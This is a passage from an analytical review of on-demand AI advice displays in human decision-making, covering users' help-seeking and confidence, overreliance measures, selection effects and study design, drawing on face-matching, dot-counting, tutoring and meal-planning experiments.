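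A case from the automatic version illustrates the second possibility. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri describes hearing a whoosh through the stethoscope that suggested an infant had a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her and says that on any other day she would have missed the sign and sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. This is one clinician's account, but it shows how someone could need advice without suspecting a problem, and so have no reason to press a button for it.

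An on-demand display is therefore poor protection against mistakes that users cannot see coming. Where such mistakes could do serious harm, the system should show at least its most serious warnings without being asked. The designer must keep those warnings rare enough that people continue to read them. In early tests, Penda's tool raised too many red alerts about details missing from patients' histories, so Penda made the threshold more lenient.

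## Testing whether people ask when they are unsure

An on-demand display works well only if people ask for advice in cases where they would be wrong alone and the AI would be right. Which cases those are depends on the user's chance of error and the AI's, and users cannot observe either when they decide whether to ask. They can go only by how confident they feel, which researchers usually ask them to rate on a scale.

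Suppose a user always follows the advice shown. If the user has a 60% chance of being right on a case and the AI has a 90% chance, asking raises the user's chance of a right answer by 30 percentage points. If the AI has only a 40% chance, asking lowers the user's chance by 20 points, even though the user may feel equally unsure in both cases. Showing that people ask when they feel unsure is therefore not enough to show that asking helps them. Their confidence must also be a reasonable guide to their mistakes, and the AI must be more accurate than they are on the cases where they ask.

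When the AI's recommendation is hidden, users have little basis for judging whether it is likely to be wrong on a particular case. People did ask for similarity scores and second opinions somewhat more often when the AI was wrong, but they could already see its recommendation.

### Confidence and requests

The dot-counting experiment by Pescetelli and colleagues examines the link between confidence and requests for advice most closely. Each of the 24 participants made 480 judgements on a scale from "certainly left" to "certainly right", which recorded both their choice of box and their confidence. In half of the blocks, they could then buy the adviser's opinion for one point. In the other half, they received the opinion free on 80% of judgements, whether they wanted it or not. A tone marked each wrong final answer, so participants could learn how reliable the adviser was.

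The adviser was a computer program, but participants saw a photograph of a smiling woman and heard a woman's recorded voice say which side she thought was correct. People may respond differently to advice that plainly comes from software.

Across all participants, the chance of asking fell from about 80% at the lowest confidence to zero at the highest. These figures combine people who asked often with people who hardly asked, so they may not describe any one person well. The researchers therefore ran a separate regression for each participant. In these regressions, confidence predicted requests and difficulty did not, whether the researchers measured difficulty by classing the judgements as easy or hard or by using the exact difference in dots.

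A person's confidence can vary even when the difficulty of the task stays the same, because someone who loses concentration may feel unsure about an easy judgement. A tool that offered advice only on cases its designers considered hard would therefore miss some of the cases where users want advice.

The price gave participants a reason to be selective. On average, they gained nothing by buying advice every time, but they could gain by buying it only for the judgements they were less sure of, if their confidence was a good guide to their accuracy.

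Participants asked more often when their first answer was wrong. *Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions* reports a similar pattern for people who could look at the evidence again, which they did after about 60% of their errors and 46% of their correct answers. However, they also looked again more often when they had to respond using a large circle on the screen than a small one (53% versus 46%), although the circle's size had nothing to do with the judgement. Small features of a display can therefore change how often people ask, even when their need for help stays the same.

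### Scoring request consistency

To measure whether a user asks for advice when unsure, a designer needs a score that does not depend on how often the user asks. One person might ask whenever they are less than certain and another only when they are guessing, yet both could be deciding entirely by their confidence. Pescetelli and colleagues used a score of this kind, called request consistency. A score of 0.5 means that confidence and requests are unrelated, and 1 means that the user was less confident every time they asked for advice than any time they declined it.

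Suppose a user handles five cases, with confidence on a scale from 1 to 50:

| Case | Confidence | Asked for advice? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Yes |
| B | 20 | No |
| C | 30 | Yes |
| D | 40 | No |
| E | 45 | No |

The score is based on every pair of one case where the user asked and one where they did not. Two requests and three refusals make six pairs. In five of them, the user was less confident on the case where they asked. The exception is C with B, because the user asked at a confidence of 30 but declined at 20. The score is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A pair with equal confidence would count as half.

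The same number is the area under a curve. For each confidence cut-off, the curve shows the share of requests at or below it on the vertical axis and the share of refusals at or below it on the horizontal axis. At a cut-off of 10, the curve is at one half of the requests and none of the refusals. At 20, it moves across to one third of the refusals, and at 30 it rises to all of the requests. It then runs along the top to the right-hand edge. The area underneath is (1/2 × 1/3) + (1 × 2/3) = 5/6.

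In the dot-counting experiment, the scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.77. Some people's requests followed their confidence almost perfectly, while others' showed almost no relation to it. On average, a person made 78% of their requests when their confidence was below their own median, but this share ranged from 20% to 100%.

The score cannot be calculated for someone who always asks or never asks, because there are no pairs to compare. It is also unreliable for someone who rarely asks. Each participant could buy advice on about 240 judgements, so the one who bought it on 1% of them made only two or three requests.

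### From confidence to mistakes

Pescetelli and colleagues calculated a second area, comparing confidence on right and wrong answers, to test whether confidence was a good guide to accuracy. People who scored higher on this measure also asked more consistently, with a correlation of 0.67. The two scores came from different blocks, so chance patterns in one set of judgements could not have produced the link. With 24 people, though, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 0.85.

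The self-assessment scores were low, ranging from 0.54 to 0.69. Average confidence was 18 out of 50 on right answers and 14 on wrong ones. For most people, confidence was therefore more closely related to whether they asked for advice than to whether they were right.

A rough calculation shows how much self-assessment matters. Suppose a user is wrong on 30% of cases and asks on exactly the 25% where they feel least sure, so their request consistency is perfect. Suppose also that their confidence follows a bell curve for right answers and an equally wide one with a lower average for wrong answers. A user who asked at random would ask on 25% of their mistakes. With a self-assessment score of 0.54, this user would ask on about 28%. With a score of 0.69, the best in the experiment, they would ask on about 41%, and so would still make more than half of their mistakes without asking for advice.

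People might do better at work, where cases usually vary more in difficulty than these judgements did, making it easier for confidence to reflect the differences. But participants asked slightly more consistently on hard judgements than on easy ones, even though their confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy on the hard ones. High request consistency therefore doesn't prove that people ask on the cases where they need help.

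### The influence of paid advice

People are easiest to persuade when they are least confident. When the adviser disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 54% of the time in the quarter of judgements they were least confident about, and 11% in the quarter they were most confident about. If users ask mainly when unsure, they will see the advice when they are most likely to adopt it, whether it is right or wrong.

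Participants also gave more weight to advice they had bought than to free advice from the same adviser, even after the analysis allowed for their initial confidence. Pescetelli and colleagues suggest that this could be a form of the sunk cost fallacy, in which people use something because they have already paid for it. The extra weight was useful in this experiment because participants generally gave free advice too little. They changed their answer after only 32% of disagreements with an adviser who was more accurate than they were.

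Participants received paid advice only when they chose it, whereas free advice arrived without a request. The difference could therefore come from wanting the advice, paying for it, or both. A button for requesting free advice might have some of the same effect, as the free requests in the face-matching experiment also suggest.

In *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, Gino (2008) reported three experiments on whether the cost of advice affects its use. According to the British Psychological Society, students gave more weight to paid advice than to free advice of the same quality, and more still when the price went up. Relying heavily on these results would be unwise. After questions arose about data in some of Gino's other work, researchers set up a project to record where the data in Gino's papers came from. The project's entry for this paper, Many Co-Authors' *Living #136*,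 contains no statement from the author. The evidence from Pescetelli and colleagues is independent of Gino's data, but it comes from 24 people and does not isolate the effect of price.

### Asking in order to test the adviser

A request doesn't always mean that the user needs help, because someone with a new adviser may ask about a case they are sure of to see whether the adviser gets it right. In *On the uses of confidence judgements to guide behaviour*, a University of Oxford doctoral thesis, Carlebach (2020) tested this idea in three experiments with a similar dot-counting task.

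After giving an answer and rating their confidence, participants chose between hearing an adviser's opinion and taking a second, longer look at the dots. In the first of these experiments, with 25 people in the analysis, the adviser changed after every 60 judgements. Some advisers were right only half the time, and others were always right. Participants did not know how accurate each adviser was and got no feedback on individual answers.

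Carlebach expected participants to choose advice most often at both extremes of confidence, to get help when they were unsure and to test the adviser when they were sure. They did choose advice most often when they were most confident, but there was no increase at the lowest confidence. This pattern was clear in the first half of each block but not in the second, when participants had presumably formed an opinion of the adviser. They also chose advice more often from better advisers, so they had learned something about the advisers' quality without any feedback.

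Carlebach then told half of a new group of 50 people how accurate each adviser was. Those without this information again chose advice most often when they were most confident. The informed participants tended to choose advice more often when they were less confident. The difference between the two groups was clear, but the trend among the informed participants was only just statistically significant, and no two levels of confidence differed significantly once Carlebach corrected for the number of comparisons.

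The last experiment, with 80 people online, varied feedback instead. Without feedback, participants chose advice more often at the lowest and highest levels of confidence than in between. When they saw the correct answer after every judgement, confidence no longer reliably predicted whether they chose advice.

Participants in all three experiments had to choose either advice or another look. When they were already certain, another look was of little use, so they lost almost nothing by choosing advice to test the adviser. They could also take another look instead of asking for advice when they were unsure. Most on-demand displays let a confident user move on to the next case, so users may test the adviser less often with them.

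Requests made to test the AI could distort a pilot study. Participants in the face-matching experiment did not know how accurate the AI was and got no feedback, so they may have made some requests just to see how good its advice was. If new users do the same, their request consistency will look poor at first, even if they later ask mostly when unsure. A designer can reduce the problem by telling users how accurate the AI is before they start and by analysing early and late requests separately.

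### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

The choice to ask also depends on what the user thinks of the adviser. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Before planning each event, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in their own ability to plan it and in the AI's information about it. They could then write a plan alone or press a button to see one from ChatGPT. Everyone who pressed the button for a given event saw the same plan.

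Participants asked for the AI's advice on 81% of events. They were more likely to ask when they were less confident in themselves or more confident in the AI. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about five, and the same increase in self-confidence divided them by about five. How often people used generative AI in everyday life did not predict how often they asked.

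Participants gave these ratings before they began planning, so the ratings describe how well people expected to do, whereas in the dot-counting experiments people rated an answer they had just given. Someone can feel confident about planning a dinner party and then get stuck halfway through, and a rating made beforehand will not reflect that. Rating their own ability and the AI's just before seeing the button may also have prompted people to compare the two.

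The study offers less evidence on whether each person picked the right moments to ask. Of the 200 participants, 126 asked on all four events and 16 on none, so 71% would have no request consistency score. Much of the relationship between confidence and asking may come from differences between people who habitually ask and people who don't.

Participants who asked for advice often copied it. For events where they had asked, 53% of their plans were more than 80% similar to the AI's text on a standard measure of textual overlap. Colombatto and colleagues had removed one important step from each AI plan to see whether people would notice. That step appeared in 15% of the plans written with advice and 30% of those written without it. The plans written with advice were otherwise more complete, covering 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27%. A language model scored the plans.

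People who ask for help may also be worse or less interested planners, which could explain part of these differences. In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues therefore randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and this time removed three steps from each AI plan. Participants who received advice included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for those who didn't. The difference in completeness also shrank, to 56% against 44%. Receiving advice does seem to make people overlook what it leaves out, but comparing people who chose it with people who declined it probably exaggerates the effect.

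In the second experiment, 25% of the plans were more than 80% similar to the AI's text, less than half the share among people who had asked for it. This is consistent with the worry that people rely more on advice they requested. But the participants were different, and the second experiment included people who would never have asked, so the gap does not show that asking increased copying.

### Asking an AI that is usually wrong

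If confidence in the AI leads people to ask for its advice, misplaced confidence can lead them to ask when they would do better without it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied an extreme case by choosing six questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could answer or say they did not know.

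In the two experiments with reported request counts, participants without money at stake asked the AI on an average of 5.4 and 5.3 of the six questions. When participants could win ten cents for a right answer and lose ten cents for a wrong one, they asked on 4.9 and 4.5. Without money at stake, people with access to the AI got 10 to 11% of the questions right, compared with 28% for people without access. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with access scored 76 on a 100-point scale for confidence in their answers, compared with 30 for people without access.

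Participants had good reason to feel unsure, since people without the AI got most of the questions wrong. Asking was therefore consistent with low confidence, but it made them less accurate because the AI was even worse. The experiments show that people can keep asking for advice that harms their accuracy. Request consistency would not reveal this problem, because it leaves out the AI's chance of error. The experiments do not show whether people can tell which questions an AI is likely to get wrong, because this AI got nearly all of them wrong.

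The experiments also suggest that asking people to rate their confidence can change what they do. In the first two experiments, people with no AI and no money at stake left 36% and 44% of questions unanswered. That share fell to 17% when participants had to rate their confidence after each question, and was 32% in the next experiment, which dropped the ratings. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the ratings encouraged guessing. A pilot study that collects confidence ratings should therefore include some users who don't give them, to check whether the ratings change how often people ask.

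### Students who do not ask, or ask too soon

Designers of educational software faced the same problem much earlier. An intelligent tutoring system sets a student problems, responds to each step and usually offers hints on request. Aleven and Koedinger (2000), in *Limitations of Student Control*, studied whether students know when they need help and found that they often did not ask for a hint even after several errors.

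Students also ask for help too soon. Tutoring systems often give increasingly specific hints, so a student can click through them quickly to reach the answer. According to LearnLab's page *The Help Tutor*, these rapid consecutive requests made up 30% of students' actions in one study. The equivalent in a decision tool is pressing the button for advice before looking at the case.

Researchers tried to correct both habits with the Help Tutor, software that commented on students' use of hints as they worked. A later review by Aleven, Roll and colleagues, *Help Helps, but only so Much*, reports that in a classroom study this feedback led students to use hints more deliberately. But they did not learn better as a result. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* states that the researchers had not achieved the effect they wanted under any conditions, and suggests that students may skip hints because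 they lack motivation rather than knowledge of when to ask.

Copying an answer defeats the purpose of a student's exercise, while a professional can copy a correct answer without harming that decision. But the tutoring research is still a useful warning for anyone training users to ask at better moments, because people who know they need help do not always ask for it. A tutoring system normally tells students when a step is wrong, so many of those who did not ask must have known they were in difficulty.

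### The confidently mistaken user

People who are confidently wrong will not ask for advice. In Carlebach's first advice experiment, with judgements split into six groups by confidence, participants' first answers were wrong 39% of the time in the least confident group and 9% of the time in the most confident group. If the six groups were equal in size, about a third of all mistakes were in the more confident half of the judgements. Someone who asked for advice only on the less confident half would get no advice on those mistakes.

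A little knowledge may make people less likely to ask for advice. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes an experiment on diagnosing diseases in which brief exposure to the relevant knowledge tended to make participants overconfident. They sought further information 15 percentage points less often than people with no such knowledge, and 22 points less often than people who had studied for longer. They were choosing whether to get more information about the case, not whether to see AI advice, but the same overconfidence could lead a newly trained user to ignore a button for requesting advice.

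Direct evidence on how overconfidence affects the search for information is still scarce, according to *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing*. Overconfidence can keep even careful users who ask consistently from seeing advice they need. A border guard who is certain that a traveller matches a passport photograph has no reason to press the key that reveals the AI's verdict, even if that verdict is a correct "mismatch".

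## Measuring overreliance when some advice is never seen

A border guard who lets an impostor through may have copied the AI's wrong verdict or made the same mistake without looking at it. When the verdict is always displayed, researchers usually count both cases as overreliance, because the guard's final answer matched the verdict on the screen. When the verdict is shown only on request, researchers have to decide how to treat unseen predictions, which are what the AI would have advised on cases where the user didn't ask. The same data can show overreliance rising or falling, depending on that decision.

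### Three figures from the same data

In an invented example, two groups of users each handle 100 cases on which the AI is wrong, and every case has two possible answers. The group with an always-on display follows the AI on 40 cases. The group with an on-demand display asks for advice on 25 cases and follows it on 15. This group never sees the advice on the other 75, but its own answers happen to match the AI's wrong answer on 10 of them.

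| What it measures | On-demand | Always-on |
|---|---|---|
| How often users accept wrong advice once they have seen it | 15 of 25 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| How often users see wrong advice and give it as their answer, per 100 cases | 15 | 40 |
| How often the final answer matches the AI's error, seen or unseen, per 100 cases | 25 | 40 |

The 60% covers only cases in which someone asked for the advice. It helps in deciding what to show next to the revealed advice, because a high rate means that people who ask need help spotting errors. It does not show whether the display prevents mistakes, because it leaves out the 75 cases in which the wrong advice stayed hidden.

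The 15 is an upper limit on the mistakes that the advice caused, because some users would have given the same wrong answer without it. Comparing it with the always-on figure of 40 makes the on-demand display look better than it is, because the 40 includes mistakes that users would have made anyway, while the 15 leaves out the 10 that users made without looking at the advice.

The fair comparison is between 25 and 40, the total numbers of wrong answers under each display. The on-demand display leads to 15 fewer errors per 100 of these cases. If there were more than two possible answers, users could also make mistakes that the AI did not, and those would need a separate count.

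To find out how many errors the advice caused, researchers also need to know how users would have done alone. Suppose they would have got 18 of the 100 cases wrong, made up of the 10 already counted and 8 of the 25 on which they asked for advice. If wrong advice never leads anyone to the right answer, it caused 22 errors with the always-on display and 7 with the on-demand one. Researchers cannot work out the 8 from final answers, so they need users' first answers or a comparison without AI, such as the one Kokje and colleagues included in their third experiment.

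That experiment, which revealed the AI's verdict only when it contradicted the participant's first answer, also shows how much the result can depend on the measure used. Participants saw and accepted a wrong verdict on 0.9% of all decisions, compared with 2.1% when the verdict was always visible. On another 1.9%, they made the same mistake as the AI in their first answer, so they saw no verdict. Overreliance on advice they had seen therefore fell by more than half, but the share of answers matching the AI's errors rose by about a third, from 2.1% to 2.8%.

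The three figures leave out the cases where the AI is right, which are usually far more common. If the AI is right 92.5% of the time, 100 wrong predictions come with about 1,233 right ones. If the error rate on those right predictions rose by 1.2 percentage points, it would cancel out the 15 errors avoided in the example. Raees and Papangelis found that studies tend to focus on overreliance and somewhat neglect underreliance. This neglect is especially risky when a display also hides correct advice.

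### Measures that use a first answer

Researchers often record people's answers before showing them the advice, to try to separate copying from coincidental agreement. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two such measures, neither of which accounts for whether the advice was right. The switch fraction is how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they move a numerical estimate towards the AI's.

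Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that do. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas:

- Relative AI reliance takes the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and gives the share on which the person ended up with the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance takes the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and gives the share on which the person kept the right answer.

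These measures can be badly misleading when people see advice only on request. Someone who never asks has no reason to change a first answer, so if all cases are counted, they would score 1 for relative self-reliance and 0 for relative AI reliance, even though they never rejected any advice, right or wrong. Researchers should calculate the scores only from cases where the person saw the advice, which leaves a person who never asks with no score.

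The problem affects most established methods. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer before they saw the advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They assume that the person consults the AI before deciding, but users of an on-demand display often do not.

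Their work also gives a reason not to judge a display by overreliance alone. They measure how much people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and separately how much they lose by following it on the wrong cases. To do this, they compare people with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but on the best cases. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law school admission test. Participants followed the AI more than they should have, but this worsened their results only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions worsened them much more. A display that only makes people follow the AI less could therefore lower overreliance without improving decisions much.

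### The selection effect

In the invented example, users accepted 60% of the wrong advice they asked for and 40% of the wrong advice that appeared automatically. This difference does not show that asking makes people less critical, because users chose the 25 cases they asked about, and probably chose the ones they were least sure of. The 100 always-on cases include many on which users were confident enough to reject the AI. This distortion is called the selection effect, and it arises because the cases people ask about differ from the cases they don't.

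Participants in the dot-counting experiment by Pescetelli and colleagues were much easier to persuade when they were unsure, so its results show roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose that disagreements are equally common at every level of confidence and that asking does not change how people treat advice. At the rates in that experiment, a person who sees all the advice would change their answer after about 30% of disagreements, but a person who asks only in the least confident quarter of cases would change it after 54%. Advice would seem almost twice as persuasive when people ask for it, but only because they ask when they are unsure.

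Differences between people can add to the distortion. Participants who bought advice more often also changed their minds more often when they got it free (a correlation of 0.66). Frequent askers supply most of the requested cases, so the results for those cases mainly reflect people who are easier to persuade. Matching askers with similar people, as Lu and colleagues did, can reduce differences between people but not between the cases they ask about.

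Selection can also make people look more critical than they are. In the third face-matching experiment, participants saw a wrong verdict only after they had answered correctly, when they were well placed to reject it.

### Comparing whole displays

If researchers assign the displays at random, they can still compare all the cases under one display with all the cases under the other, whatever users chose to do. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis. They compare patients by the treatment each patient was assigned, including those who never took it.

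The first face-matching experiment allows this kind of comparison because neither display was tested with better participants or easier faces. Every participant used both displays. Kokje and colleagues varied the order and used two versions of the experiment so that each pair of faces appeared with both displays.

A designer can learn from this comparison whether people make fewer mistakes with the on-demand display, but not why. They might ask at the right moments, think harder while the advice is hidden, or see less advice from a poor AI. The comparison also can't show whether asking for advice makes people more willing to accept it.

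### Isolating the effect of asking

One approach is to record a first answer and a confidence rating under both displays, then compare requested advice with advice that appeared automatically when people were equally confident. Pescetelli and colleagues collected the data for this comparison with both paid and free advice. *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task* describes a similar set-up, in which people answered word puzzles and then either saw advice or could buy it.

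The drawback is that requiring a first answer makes both displays answer-first, which may change the results. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found that those who answered first came closer to relying on the AI the right amount but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Confidence ratings are also imprecise, so two cases with the same rating may differ in how unsure the person was.

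Guo and colleagues describe a hypothetical experiment that partly avoids the problem. Participants first judge 20 cases alone and later judge the same 20 with the AI, so the second round could use an ordinary on-demand display. However, this doubles the work, and people may remember their earlier answers. An easier check is to require initial answers from a random half of the users and see whether this changes how often they request advice.

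Another option is to show the advice on a random sample of the cases where the user did not ask, say one in ten, just before the user submits an answer. Comparing the sample with the rest of that group shows how many errors the hidden advice would have prevented or caused. But the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of asking, because people are likely to be more confident on cases where they do not ask than on cases where they do. Users may also resent the interruption, or ask less because they expect the advice to appear anyway. If users do not ask to see 75 of every 100 wrong predictions, the system would reveal only seven or eight of those 75.

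Researchers can also ask whether people want advice without letting the answer control what they see. In *Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis*, a study of people with psychotic-like experiences, participants said after each piece of advice whether they would like more, knowing that their answer would not affect how much they got. If an AI system asked the same question and then showed advice at random, researchers could measure the effect of advice separately for people who wanted it and people who did not. But people may answer carelessly when their answer changes nothing. They would have a reason to answer honestly if the system followed their answer in most cases and chose at random in the rest, but it would then sometimes have to refuse a request.

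A third design, which psychologists call a yoked control, pairs two users who work through the same cases. Whenever the first user asks for advice, the second sees the same advice automatically. Differences in the difficulty of the cases therefore cannot explain the result. However, a face pair that puzzles one user may be obvious to the other. This is a serious drawback, because confidence, but not difficulty, predicted requests in the dot-counting experiment. If the second user is more confident, they will find it easier to reject wrong advice, and asking will look more harmful than it is.

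A designer who only has to choose between two displays can compare them as wholes, without isolating the effect of asking. The most useful addition is to reveal some unrequested advice at random, because this shows what users lose by not asking.

### How few wrong-advice cases remain

Researchers can observe overreliance only when the AI is wrong, and an AI that is right 92.5% of the time makes three mistakes in 40 cases. So few mistakes limit statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size.

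In the first face-matching experiment, 80 people each judged 80 pairs with each display. The AI was wrong on six of the 80 pairs, so participants made 480 decisions per display where the AI was wrong. If they asked for advice on those pairs at the overall rate of 26.5%, they saw a wrong verdict on only about 127 of the 480 on-demand decisions, or fewer than two per person. Similarly, in Lu and colleagues' study, the 31 people who asked for second opinions from the more agreeable peers made 155 decisions where the AI was wrong, and asked for a second opinion on about half of them.

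Even if these face-matching decisions were independent, comparing 127 requested verdicts with 480 always-visible ones would give a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. The decisions also involve only 12 face pairs. If the AI's mistake is obvious on one of them, that pair can noticeably change the result. Recruiting more people will not fix this, so the study needs more pairs on which the AI is wrong.

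To detect a fall from 40% to 30% in the share of answers that match the AI's errors, a study would need about 350 wrong-advice cases per display, or about 60 people at six cases each. This rough estimate assumes independent decisions, an 80% chance of detecting the effect and the usual 5% significance threshold.

Suppose the researchers want to detect whether people accept 50% of the wrong advice they request, compared with 40% when it appears automatically. They need about 385 wrong-advice cases in each group. If people request advice in a quarter of cases, the on-demand group must face about 1,540 wrong predictions. That requires about 20,500 cases in total, with more than 250 people judging 80 each. The study would need over four times as many people, and the selection effect would still distort the comparison.

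If different people use each display, the study needs even more people, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The sample size must grow by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of wrong-advice cases per person and *r* is the correlation between that person's decisions. With six cases and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, so each display needs 120 people instead of 60.

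Making the AI wrong more often would produce more data from the same number of people. *I know better! Emerging metacognition allows adolescents to ignore false advice* describes an experiment with an adviser that was right 70% of the time, and so wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The researchers chose that rate partly so that participants would not follow all of the advice or ignore all of it. In the word-puzzle experiment, half of the advice was low quality.

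But people may behave differently with a less accurate AI. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2023 face-matching study by Carragher and Hancock in which people adjusted their reliance to the system's accuracy even when nobody had told them what it was. People may also ask for advice less often if it is often wrong. The overreliance rate for an AI that is wrong on half of its cases may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for one that is wrong on 7.5%. If a study will inform a decision about a real tool, it is better to keep the tool's real error rate and recruit more people, with a larger pool of cases on which the AI is wrong.

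### What to report

A report on a test of an on-demand display should contain:

- how the researchers assigned people and cases to the displays, and whether users had to answer before asking;
- the AI's accuracy, what users knew about it, and the number of different cases on which the AI was wrong;
- the request rate when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and how many people never or nearly always asked;
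- the error rate under each display across all cases, seen and unseen, with separate figures for right and wrong predictions;
- the number of right and wrong predictions that users saw and accepted, saw and rejected, matched without seeing, or contradicted without seeing;
- margins of error that allow for repeated decisions by the same people and about the same cases.

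## Overreliance and accuracy against always-on advice

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested an on-demand display alongside two other cognitive forcing designs. As a group, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with always-on advice but did not change overall accuracy. The paper does not report results for each design separately, so the effect of the on-demand display alone is unknown. The clearest evidence on showing advice only on demand comes from the first face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, which also found no significant difference in overall accuracy.

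### Choosing ingredients with an AI's help

In the 2021 experiment, 199 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers looked at photographs of meals and were asked to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten. They then had to pick a replacement that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, again from about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

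Each person judged 12 meals with each of two randomly chosen designs. The AI was wrong about three meals in each set of 12. Two designs were always-on displays that gave the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and one of these also stated the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs were an on-demand display, an answer-first display and a delayed display, all with the same kind of explanation. In a further condition, people worked without AI.

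| | No AI | Always-on designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the high-carbohydrate ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best choice of both ingredients, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Overreliance in finding the ingredient was 16 percentage points lower with the forcing designs. But when Buçinca and colleagues counted only people who had followed the AI on both the ingredient and its replacement, the rates were 26% and 30%, not a significant difference. On meals where the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs also did much worse than people with no AI. Always-on advice cut the share who found the right ingredient on those meals from 49% to 8%, and the forcing designs recovered a little under half of that loss.

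Overall accuracy hardly changed because people did worse with the forcing designs when the AI was right. Judging by the averages for all meals and for those with wrong advice, people found the right ingredient in about 72% of the meals with correct advice when the display was always on, and in about 67% with the forcing designs. The forcing designs raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals with wrong advice and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

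### One result for three designs

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, but this does not prove that they worked equally well. The five designs with AI produced 663 decisions on meals where the AI was wrong, or about 133 decisions from roughly 44 people per design. If overreliance were 56% with the on-demand display and 44% with each of the other two, the average would still be 48%, but the on-demand display would have achieved only half of the reported reduction. With so few decisions, the experiment could easily have missed a 12-point difference.

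Averaging the results of several forcing designs can be misleading. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested three ways of making people think about an AI's work in a writing task, none of which was an on-demand display. After statistical adjustment, people judged the AI's responses correctly 58% of the time with the best design, 42% with another and 33% with the worst, compared with 52% with no forcing design. The average of the three is 44%, which would suggest that forcing designs reduce accuracy, even though the best one had the highest accuracy in the experiment.

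The 2021 paper also does not report how often people asked for advice, so even a separate overreliance figure for the on-demand display would be hard to interpret. A low figure could mean that people rarely pressed the button. If they pressed it nearly every time and still relied on the AI less, that would be much better evidence that asking makes people think.

### People who enjoy thinking

Need for cognition is a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split the participants in half by score. In the higher-scoring half, overreliance in finding the ingredient was 77% with the always-on designs and 57% with the forcing designs. In the lower-scoring half, it was 50% and 37%, a difference that was not significant. These figures also combine the three forcing designs.

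The researchers concluded that forcing designs mostly help people who are already inclined to think hard, and so could widen the gap between users. The evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, only the high-scoring half of the participants got the whole decision right significantly more often with the forcing designs, but both halves found the right ingredient significantly more often (29% against 8% in the high-scoring half, and 26% against 9% in the other). The reductions in overreliance, 20 and 13 points, are also not far apart, since each of the underlying percentages has a standard error of five or six points.

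People who enjoy thinking copied the AI more often to begin with, but the other half were no better at spotting its errors. They more often chose a wrong ingredient that the AI had not suggested.

Forcing designs can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into people's decisions, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

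### The on-demand display on its own

In the first face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, all 80 participants used both displays, with an AI that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Across all pairs, the odds of a correct answer with the on-demand display were 0.93 times those with the always-on display (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.05). For a typical participant and pair, that interval corresponds to anything from a loss in accuracy of about one percentage point with the on-demand display to a gain of 0.2 points. The result is therefore consistent with a small loss in accuracy but almost rules out a worthwhile gain, at least with this AI and these users.

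Although the totals were similar, participants did slightly worse with the on-demand display when the AI was right (p = 0.049, only just significant). They did better with it when the AI was wrong, but not significantly. The evidence is stronger that the display's effect depended on whether the AI was right (p = 0.014).

Kokje and colleagues also separated the on-demand pairs by whether the participant had asked for advice. The following figures are percentages for a typical participant and pair, converted from the odds in their regression.

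| | Correct answers when the AI was right | Correct answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always-on display | 95.7% | 69% |
| On-demand display, participant asked | 97.1% | 62% |
| On-demand display, participant did not ask | 94.1% | 81% |

People followed the AI more after asking for its advice, which helped them when it was right. Their accuracy was lowest, at 62%, when they asked and the AI was wrong, but this was not significantly different from the 69% with the always-on display. People who didn't ask avoided many of the AI's errors but missed some correct verdicts that would have helped them. Compared with the always-on display, their accuracy was significantly higher when the AI was wrong and significantly lower when it was right.

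Because of the selection effect, the 12-point gap between 81% and 69% overstates how much hiding the verdict helped. People who felt sure enough not to ask would presumably have resisted some of those wrong verdicts anyway.

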